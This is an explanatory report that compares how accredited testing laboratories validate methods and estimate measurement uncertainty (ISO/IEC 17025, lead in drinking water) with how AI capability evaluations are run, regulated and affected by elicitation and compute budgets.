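# Method validation and measurement uncertainty in AI capability evaluations

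## What must an accredited testing laboratory show about its methods and results?

Method validation means gathering evidence that a test method is fit for a stated use. Measurement uncertainty is a number for the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity measured. Laboratories that test drinking water, food or electrical equipment must deal with both to gain accreditation, in which an authoritative body formally recognises that an organisation is competent to carry out specified tests. Evaluators, the organisations that test what AI models can do, also produce results that other people act on, and it is an open question whether they could meet the same conditions.

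Accredited testing laboratories must meet the conditions of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of laboratories that test products and samples or calibrate measuring instruments. LIMSwiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* traces it to a 1978 guide, which the International Organization for Standardization turned into a standard in 1999 and revised in 2005 and again in 2017, the current edition. More than 70,000 laboratories hold accreditation under the international system, according to *Global ACI*, a page of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM).

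### From the laboratory to international recognition

A water laboratory seeking accreditation applies to an accreditation body, usually the national one, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The body sends assessors to read the laboratory's records, watch its staff at work and question them about their methods. If satisfied, it grants accreditation for a scope, meaning a list of tests. A laboratory accredited only to test for lead in drinking water may not present its results for lead in paint as accredited. Some bodies also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change or add methods within one type of testing without having each one approved first.

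Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies. Six regional groups coordinate these evaluations. A body that passes can sign an arrangement whose members recognize each other's accreditations, so that a report from a laboratory in Portugal can be accepted in Japan without a second test.

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran such arrangements: the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), for laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for bodies that issue certificates. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026, as it announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). By ILAC's count, it had 159 members shortly before the launch.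 In April its chair, Brahim Houla, explained the consequences for regulators in Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Existing accreditations continue without interruption, and laws that name ILAC or IAF may stand while governments amend them. The old marks on certificates and reports should disappear by about 1 January 2029.

Global ACI is also reissuing the documents that explain how to apply the standards, under new numbers. UKAS's *Laboratory accreditation*, which lists the publications that laboratories must know, gives both the old and new numbers. Most of the literature still cites the old ones.

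| Subject | ILAC number | Global ACI number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency testing and other interlaboratory comparisons | P9 | TECH-1-008 | Mandatory |
| Uncertainty in calibration | P14 | TECH-1-009 | Mandatory |
| Traceability of results | P10 | TECH-1-011 (to come) | Mandatory |
| Decision rules and statements of conformity | G8 | TECH-1-002 | Guidance |
| Uncertainty in testing | G17 | TECH-1-003 | Guidance |

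The change is to the documents' labels. UKAS's June notice (UKAS, 2026) described the first batch as technically equivalent to the ILAC versions. Its August notice (UKAS, 2026) listed 24 more documents, again without substantive changes to the text.

### Choosing and validating a method

The main technical requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 are in five clauses: 7.2 on methods, 7.6 on uncertainty, 6.5 on traceability, 7.7 on checks and 7.8 on reports. IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018), a form that laboratories and their examiners use to tick off each requirement, gives their wording. A test for lead in drinking water shows what these clauses require in practice.

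Lead in drinking water is a convenient example because the law sets both the limit and the minimum performance of the method used to measure it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) allows 10 micrograms per litre (µg/l) until 12 January 2036 and 5 µg/l after that. The method's uncertainty and its limit of quantification, the lowest concentration it can determine acceptably well, must each be no more than 30% of the legal limit, or 3 µg/l at present. A common technique is inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry (ICP-MS), in which a very hot gas turns the sample into ions and an instrument counts those with the mass of lead.

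Under clause 7.2, a laboratory that adopts a published standard method only has to verify it. Before using the method, the laboratory must show that it can achieve the required performance, and it must keep records of the verification. Validation, which takes more work, is required for methods that the laboratory developed itself, other non-standard methods, and standard methods that it has modified or wants to use outside their intended scope.

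The clause requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary to meet the needs of the given application". The laboratory can use one or a combination of six techniques listed in a note, including measurements on reference materials (stable, uniform materials with an established property), deliberate changes to the test conditions, and comparison with other laboratories. The clause sets no minimum number of samples or minimum accuracy. The laboratory must record the performance it needed, the results it obtained, and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. After changing the method, it must determine the effect of the change and validate the method again if the change undermines the original evidence.

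For lead, other documents supply what is missing. The Standing Committee of Analysts' *Estimation of Uncertainty of Measurement for Chemical and Physico-chemical Determinands* (2023) calls for testing a new method with eleven batches of duplicate measurements, 22 results in all. It sets the limit of quantification at ten times the within-batch standard deviation. The document was written for laboratories in England and Wales but is modelled on an international standard.

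A laboratory that shortens a published ICP-MS method to save time has to validate the shortened version. In one example, duplicates of a sample with very little lead give a standard deviation of 0.1 µg/l within a batch, which gives a limit of quantification of 1.0 µg/l. (The laboratory's figures are illustrative, but the legal requirements are real.) That limit meets today's requirement of 3 µg/l and the 1.5 µg/l that will follow from the stricter limit on lead in 2036. The laboratory then declares the method fit for measuring lead in treated drinking water. It would need further evidence for muddy river water, because other substances in the sample can disturb the reading.

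Laboratories must keep their validations current, but even in an established field they sometimes fail to. DWQR's *A report on the results of the survey of analytical performance* (2004), which covered lead testing by English and Welsh water companies, found evidence that many validations were close to or past their recommended renewal date. The surveyors guessed that laboratories were waiting for the legal limit to change.

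### Estimating the uncertainty

Clause 7.6 requires a laboratory to identify the contributions to its measurement uncertainty and to account for all significant ones, including those from sampling. Calibration laboratories must evaluate uncertainty for all calibrations. Testing laboratories must evaluate it too, but where the test method rules out rigorous evaluation, they may estimate it from theoretical principles or practical experience of the method. Two notes relax the duty further. A laboratory that follows a well-recognised method satisfies the clause if the method limits the main sources of uncertainty and specifies how to present the results. Once a laboratory has established the uncertainty of a particular method, it need not evaluate it again for each result, as long as it can show that the critical influences are under control.

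For tests that yield only a yes or a no, ILAC (2021) suggests that the probability of a false positive or a false negative may be more relevant than an uncertainty interval. If a test measures a number and then converts it to a pass or a fail, the laboratory must still evaluate the uncertainty of that number.

The lead laboratory has it easier, because it can measure its errors. Its analysts run a control solution of 10 µg/l with every batch, and over 60 batches the results scatter with a standard deviation of 0.4 µg/l. For systematic error they turn to a reference material with a certified value of 10.0 µg/l. Their average on it, over 16 days, is 9.7. The shortfall of 0.3, together with a doubt of 0.1 about their own average and another 0.1 about the certified value, comes to a systematic component of 0.33. The two components combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

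√(0.4² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.52 µg/l

Doubling this figure gives the expanded uncertainty, here 1.0 µg/l. The true value should lie within that distance of the measured result about 95% of the time. The expanded uncertainty is 10% of the legal limit for the substance, and the legal maximum is 30%.

*A case study for measurement uncertainty of heavy metal analysis* (2016) gives an uncertainty budget for lead and seven other metals in drinking water. The largest contributions came from the calibration curve, which converts instrument readings into concentrations, and from recovery, the share of a known amount of metal that the method measures. Repeating a measurement many times would not have removed either contribution.

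The Standing Committee of Analysts also leaves sampling and transport out of its calculation of the 1.0 µg/l figure, although the lead in a glass of tap water depends a good deal on how long the water stood in the pipe. When laboratories omit a component like this, ILAC says accreditation bodies can encourage them to state in the report which one they left out.

### Tracing the result to a reference

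A laboratory's results could be consistent for years and still be wrong, so clause 6.5 requires metrological traceability. This means that an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations links the result to a stated reference, normally the International System of Units (SI). Each calibration in the chain adds to the uncertainty.

In the lead test, the traceability chain runs through the calibration solutions. The instrument counts ions, so the analyst measures solutions of known lead content to relate counts to concentration. The laboratory prepares these solutions from a purchased standard, whose certificate gives the concentration, the uncertainty and the link to the SI. The laboratory's balances and pipettes need calibration too. According to CALA, a Canadian accreditation body, mass, temperature and volume are the three measurements for which most analytical laboratories need traceability.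 National measurement institutes are at the top of the chain and compare results with one another. In *SIM.QM-S7*, a comparison coordinated by the Canadian and Mexican institutes, 16 institutes from 15 countries measured trace metals in drinking water by methods of their own choice, mostly ICP-MS.

When a quantity cannot be traced to the SI, the clause accepts another appropriate reference, such as the certified value of a reference material, or the result of a specified method or consensus standard. The method must be clearly described, accepted as giving results fit for the intended use, and supported by suitable comparisons. One example from water testing is oxidisability, roughly the amount of oxidising chemical that a sample uses up under fixed conditions. The directive names one reference method for it, EN ISO 8467, and a laboratory that changed the heating time would in effect be measuring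 something else. The standard therefore allows quantities that are defined only by a procedure, but it still requires the laboratory to have a reference.

### Checking the results, then reporting them

Validation shows that a method worked at one time, and clause 7.7 requires the laboratory to keep monitoring its results afterwards. The laboratory must plan this monitoring, record the data so that trends can be seen, and act when results fall outside limits set beforehand. The clause lists eleven kinds of check, including control materials, repeat tests and blind samples, to use "where appropriate". In the illustrative laboratory, the control solution should read between 8.5 and 10.9 µg/l, three standard deviations either side of its usual 9.7. When it reads 11.2 one morning, the analysts hold back that batch and look for the cause.

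The same clause requires comparison with other laboratories, but only "where available and appropriate". Usually this means proficiency testing, in which a provider sends the same material to many laboratories and judges each one's answer. The Standing Committee of Analysts notes that there may be only a few rounds a year, so a laboratory can wait two years or more for the six results it needs for a robust comparison. Schemes that take the average of all participants' results as the right answer have another weakness, because errors peculiar to some laboratories affect the value used to judge them all.

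Clause 7.8 requires a test report to identify the method and the item, disclose departures from the method and state that the results relate only to the items tested. The report must also include uncertainty when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the result meets a limit. ILAC stresses that this is a strict requirement despite the conditions, and recommends reporting uncertainty routinely.

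If a laboratory reports that an item passes or fails, it must also apply a decision rule, which states how to account for measurement uncertainty. For example, a customer's sample might measure 9.4 ± 1.0 µg/l of lead against a limit of 10. It passes under a rule that compares the measured value with the limit, but not under one that requires the whole interval to lie below the limit, because the interval reaches 10.4. The standard permits either rule, provided that the laboratory documents the rule and the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting an item. If the customer or a regulation prescribes the rule, the laboratory need not consider that risk further. For lead, European law forbids using the permitted uncertainty as extra tolerance, so a supplier cannot excuse a result of 10.6 on the ground that the true value might be 9.9.

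### Accreditation of a laboratory and certification of a product

Suppose the verdict is a pass. The accreditation body has recognised the laboratory as competent to measure lead, and the laboratory has reported on one bottle of water. Nobody has certified the water supply or the brass tap the water came from.

Certifying the tap would be the job of a different organisation, a product certification body, which works to ISO/IEC 17065 and decides whether a product meets a set of requirements. It may use a laboratory's test report as part of its evidence. A note to clause 7.8.7 of ISO/IEC 17025 distinguishes the opinions that a laboratory may add to its report from product certification. ILAC's international arrangement used to cover testing and IAF's covered certification. Global ACI's single arrangement now covers both, so it is more important to ask what an advertised accreditation is for.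 If an AI evaluator gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, that would mean that assessors had found it competent to run the tests in its scope, not that the models it tests are safe.

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. It consists of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scoring method. For example, an evaluator might give a model 100 computer-security problems, connect it to the necessary tools through software known as a scaffold, and count the problems it solves. Three features make it doubtful that such a test can meet the clauses above. First, the score depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. An evaluator who puts more effort into elicitation may well get a higher score from the same model, whereas a chemist's effort does not change how much lead is in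 the water. Second, results vary between runs because models usually generate their answers with an element of chance, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Third, a water laboratory can buy a solution with a certified lead content as a reference standard, but no supplier sells a model with a certified level of skill at breaking into computers.

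## Who now asks AI evaluators to prove that their methods are valid?

Governments have begun to want outside checks on the most capable AI models, but most of their rules concern the evaluators, and few concern the quality of the tests. In the United States, much of the activity concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists the American laws and bills as of October 2026. The table below gives the main ones, together with the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

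| Measure | Status | Who must bring in an outside body | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Nobody | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nobody | Pilot with up to five IVOs |
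| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | None unless Congress passes it |
| White House Accord | Released 29 September 2026 | Companies that signed | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

### California asks for a description of the methods

SB 813 lets AI auditors apply to be designated as IVOs. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state will not endorse any AI system that one has assessed. Under the signed text, reproduced in the legislation tracker GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must give the Government Operations Agency "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether the applicant identifies the metrics and methodologies it bases its risk assessments on. Once designated, an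 IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methodologies, from which it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

These are all disclosure requirements. An applicant could meet them by listing 100 computer-security problems and explaining how it scores them, without ever having run the set twice on the same model. The agency can ask for documents to verify that the application is accurate, but an accurate application doesn't show that the methods work. Kalkar and colleagues quote "documented methods" as a condition of designation, but the signed act does not contain that phrase or mention ISO/IEC 17025, validity or measurement uncertainty.

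Earlier drafts went further. A 2025 version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have had the Attorney General weigh "the viability and rigor of the applicant's evaluation methods". A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems. Legislators removed both provisions and reduced what a developer could gain from a favourable assessment. One draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless a plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final act, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

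The agency could still restore some of this when it writes its criteria. It must consider existing standards from national and international organisations, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It is free to borrow the validation clause of ISO/IEC 17025. But the act steers it towards auditing by telling it to align its criteria, where practicable, with existing audit and assurance standards. The act also defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which is quite different from measuring what a model can do.

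### Illinois audits the developer's compliance

Of these laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to pay for an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In a law firm memorandum, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit as the main step beyond the similar laws in California and New York.

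The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that comes from financial auditing. It must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its report must state the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. The audit provisions do not mention ISO/IEC 17025, validity or uncertainty.

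The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act, and above all with its own frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60 of 100 hard security problems, and a new model solves 52. The auditor can check that the developer ran the test, applied its threshold and published the required summary. The act does not require the auditor to ask whether another week of work on prompts and tools, known as elicitation, would have raised the score to 60 or higher. If the framework promised a certain standard of elicitation, the auditor would have to check that the developer met it. The legal requirements for test methods are therefore about as strict as the developer chooses to make them.

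Two other provisions could strengthen it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a developer could commit to ISO/IEC 17025 or parts of it. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that presented a weak test as proof of safety might violate this rule. Levi and colleagues report penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

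### Connecticut, Ohio and Congress

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the IVO model, describes their task as verifying AI models against "risk mitigation and harm prevention standards". These standards apply to the models and don't specify how an IVO should show that its own tests can tell a compliant model from a non-compliant one. An institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot, which might help answer that question.

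Companies that pass verification in Connecticut gain support for their case in private lawsuits. This could matter more for evaluation methods than the text's provisions on expertise. A plaintiff who has to overcome a favourable verification has a strong reason to ask how often the test misses a dangerous model, and a court may raise that question before any regulator does.

Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, links methods to official approval most directly. The licence it proposes would be voluntary. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, an organisation seeking one would have to show that its methods are sufficiently rigorous for the risks it chooses to assess, and the Attorney General could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete.

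In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce to verify that developers are mitigating catastrophic risks. Any rule on validity would depend on evaluation frameworks and standards that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be asked to develop and has not yet written. As of October 2026, the bill had only been introduced, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. A House discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on IVOs, with CAISI as the main licensing body.

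Lawmakers have a reasonable motive for putting off the details. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what people want them to measure. A method written into a statute in 2026 could be useless two years later. But if lawmakers wait, an IVO may gain official standing, and its reports may gain weight in court, before anyone has examined whether its tests work.

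### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The Accord commits its signatories to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know what standards to judge the controls by.

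Even when those standards arrive, they may not cover whether the tests are valid. An internal control might be a rule against releasing a model until the security team has signed off on its evaluation. An auditor can confirm that the team signed off every time without learning whether the evaluation would have detected a dangerous model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who qualifies to do the assessments. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation "where appropriate". Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules.

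### Europe's code, and a British roadmap

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses terms closer to a laboratory's. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Appendix 3 of that chapter asks for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

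These terms have fairly settled meanings in experimental science. In the example of the 100 security problems, the evaluation lacks internal validity if a software fault stopped the model from running some commands, because the low score then reflects the fault. It lacks external validity if the problems are textbook exercises and success on them does not predict success against a real company's network. It lacks reproducibility if a second team, given the same model and materials, gets a clearly different score.

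Internal and external validity together cover a good part of what ISO/IEC 17025 means by a method that is fit for its intended use. The three properties do not include measurement uncertainty or traceability, but an evaluator might end up estimating uncertainty anyway, since it is hard to claim that two scores agree without knowing how much scores normally vary. Like the laboratory standard, the code leaves those doing the testing to decide how much evidence is enough. A laboratory, however, has to convince an assessor from an accreditation body, who has seen how other laboratories handled the same problem.

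The nearest European equivalent would be the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that checks whether developers of these models comply with the AI Act. It is working on a system for scoring external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop on 15 July 2026 at which experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal. The criteria cover independence and qualifications, and the AI Office expects qualified evaluators to have both expertise in the subject being tested and the skills to evaluate systemic risks. Participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns, and the AI Office published its replies in October as views that may change. The score would apply to the evaluator, so an organisation with excellent staff could score well while using a test that nobody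 had validated.

Britain has taken a looser approach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under a government that has since left office, discusses interventions to raise quality but, as a policy paper about building a market, places no legal duty on evaluators. It puts the number of companies selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom at over 524, with about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, and notes that independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market.

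### Qualified people and validated methods

Rules about expertise are easier to write than rules about methods, and they are useful because an unqualified team can spoil a good test, but they cannot replace validation. Kalkar and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 17025 to make this point: showing that an evaluator can apply a method properly does not establish that the method supports the claims made from it. They note that American regulators already insist on evidence of validity in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance calls for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing guidance calls for applicants to compare computer models of reactor accidents with experiments.

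For AI, they propose dividing the work. Research bodies or measurement institutes would run validation studies and share the test materials. Each IVO would justify its choice of method for each question, and the body that designates IVOs would judge whether the justification is good enough. A standards body would set minimum requirements, including acceptable ways of treating uncertainty. An IVO with no validated or sufficiently reliable method for a question would have to say so.

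An AI evaluator applying for accreditation today would often use tests it wrote itself, so it would have to do full validation, not just verification. The proposal would move part of that work to institutions that have the resources for it, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that such institutions have not yet been set up for AI.

### Has anyone accredited a laboratory to test AI models?

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing of any kind, so national accreditation bodies could in principle consider an application from an AI evaluator now. They would lack an agreed account of what validation, uncertainty and traceability should look like for a capability test. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist at present, which is too strong if taken literally. Their statement is also a general judgement about the field, and it does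 not rule out that some country's accreditation body has already accredited a laboratory for a narrow kind of AI test.

Desai describes Schellman's services as "accredited AI assurance", but that phrase does not establish that the accreditation covers testing either, because accreditation bodies also accredit organisations that do no testing. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Accreditation for that would be evidence that a firm can audit procedures, but not that it can measure whether a model can break into a computer.

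The scope of a testing laboratory's accreditation must identify at least the kind of item tested, the property measured and the method used. A laboratory accredited only to measure the error rate of face-recognition software on a fixed set of photographs could truthfully advertise itself as an accredited AI testing laboratory. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would need a scope such as "success rate of language models with command-line access on multi-step computer-security tasks, by in-house method, version 3", and its assessors would first ask for an exact definition of that success rate.

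## What exactly is measured when a model's capability is tested?

The measurand is the specific quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. When a laboratory tests a water sample for lead, the measurand is the concentration of lead in that sample, and two chemists using different instruments are still measuring the same quantity. Two evaluators testing "the model's cyber capability" might be measuring different quantities. One could give the model a single short attempt at each of 100 security problems, while the other allows ten long attempts at each and a full set of hacking tools. If they reported 30 and 70 problems solved, both results could be correct.

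### The conditions that define a score

To specify the measurand, an evaluator has to describe the system it tested, the conditions of the test and how it scored the answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the system's identity, such as its name and version, from its operational context, such as access method, settings, tools and computing limits. The table gives such a description for the 100 security problems, using invented choices. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and a token budget caps how many a model may use.

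| Condition | Illustrative choice | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version of 1 October 2026 | Another version under the same name may be stronger or weaker |
| Serving provider | The developer's own service | Another provider may run a compressed copy |
| Safeguards | Off | With safeguards on, refusals count as failures |
| Prompt | Prompt 7, printed in full | Unclear instructions lower the score |
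| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold 2.1, command line, no internet | With internet access, the model may look up the answers |
| Reasoning effort | High | Lower effort is cheaper and usually scores lower |
| Token budget | 10 million per attempt | A smaller budget cuts off the longest problems |
| Attempts | Five per problem | More attempts give more chances of success |
| Scoring | Solved if the model finds a hidden string | Partial credit raises the score |
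| Aggregation | Mean over the five attempts | Counting the best attempt raises the score |

Even the first row can be ambiguous. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, two successive versions of Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) notes that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. If a report gave only the model's name, readers would not know which version was tested.

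The provider matters for a similar reason. In July 2026, government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*. It says that companies serving the same underlying model may deliver materially different capabilities, and therefore advises evaluators to record the provider along with the model version, prompt templates, settings and exact version of the evaluation code.

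The last row can change a score more than any other. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at each of 100 problems and has a 30% chance of success on every attempt. Its expected score is 30 if the evaluator averages over attempts. If one success in five is enough, the expected score is 83, since the chance of five failures is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It falls to 16 if the model must succeed on most of its attempts, and to less than one if it must succeed on all five. The evaluator could compute all four scores from the same 500 attempts.

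*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, shows the same effect on easy questions. It gave 18 models 544 elementary questions in families of four close variants, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, and reached 100% when the best of repeated tries counted. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

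These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The choice between lenient and strict counting also arises with dangerous capabilities. An attacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one success, so the lenient score better reflects the danger. If a failed attempt would alert the victim, consistency matters more.

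A score may also describe either these 100 problems or all problems like them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes the two in NIST AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of evaluation. The choice affects how uncertain the score is, as the section after next explains.

### Elicitation, step by step

The label "Prompt 7" in the table implies that someone tried at least six other prompts. Trying different prompts is elicitation, which the Network treats as an experimental process. Its advice amounts to five steps when applied to the 100 problems.

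1. The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test, the ability it should measure and how the chosen problems relate to that ability.
2. It splits the problems into three sets that do not overlap. The Network suggests two to five problems for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, so the split might be 4, 72 and 24.
3. Staff run the model on the exploratory set and read the transcripts for misread instructions, formatting errors and refusals. They also compare the results with published ones, because a large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving a degraded copy.
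4. They adjust the prompt, reasoning effort and other settings on the tuning set. For every configuration they record what they changed, why, and how the score moved, including the configurations they discarded.
5. They fix the final configuration and run it on the evaluation set, which nobody has looked at during tuning. That score is the one they report.

The Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose each of 20 prompts gives the model a 50% chance on every problem. On 72 tuning problems, each prompt should yield about 36 successes, but the luckiest will typically yield about 44, or 61%. Reporting that figure would overstate the model's ability by 11 percentage points, since the same prompt would average about 50% on 24 fresh problems.

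Setting problems aside for tuning leaves fewer for the final test. With 24 problems, each is worth about four percentage points. Under a developer's framework that treats a model as dangerous at a 60% success rate, the classification would depend on whether the model solves 14 or 15 of the 24. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning problems usually matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of problems can keep a much larger share for the final run.

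Much of the Network's advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that uses the term "performance optimisation" for elicitation. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the institute released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks for models and AI agents, which are models that use tools and act in steps. The Network still cited the draft when it completed its own document in July.

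### Tests that the guidance leaves out

The Network's document covers only existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions that software can mark. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which the model carries out long tasks with tools; red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards; and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, for example, an internet search. Evaluators rely heavily on these formats to test for dangerous capabilities. Breaking into a computer network is an agentic task, and uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

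The gap is partly one of timing. The Network says that many of its practices apply to agentic tests too, and refers readers to other guidance for the rest. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to agree further practices, with particular attention to agents. For uplift studies, NIST published an initial draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opens for comment until 22 February. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI.)

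The Network's document also leaves out advice on building new tests and interpreting results, so an evaluator that writes its own hacking tasks, as many do, would find little in it on what ISO/IEC 17025 calls validation.

### How far scores move

Researchers have measured the computing budget better than any other part of elicitation, because they can raise it in steps and keep everything else the same. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular, a security company, reported on tests of models released up to November 2025. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Software condensed the record of earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its working memory.

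AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. The samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and the teams could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern, with no plateau, in two simulated attacks, one on a corporate network and one on an industrial control system.

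Larger budgets were not especially expensive. An average run at AISI's limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Comparing 20 prompts at full budget would cost about $71,000, which helps explain why many evaluators settle for less.

Token budgets also affect the length of task a model seems able to complete. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts it at roughly 2 hours for the strongest models with 2.5 million tokens per task, and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI says the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours. The estimated trend in progress among models released over the past year was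 also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A "time horizon" reported without a budget could be either 2 hours or 14. Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the spread of values that a loose definition allows. Evaluators can reduce it only by defining the quantity more fully, not by repeating the test.

The effect varies a good deal outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran five public benchmarks on six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They compared each benchmark's usual published budget with a much larger one.

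| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
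| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. On the same two benchmarks, performance rose by about 25% when AISI increased the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench is an exception, since every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied by 11.0 points either side of the average.

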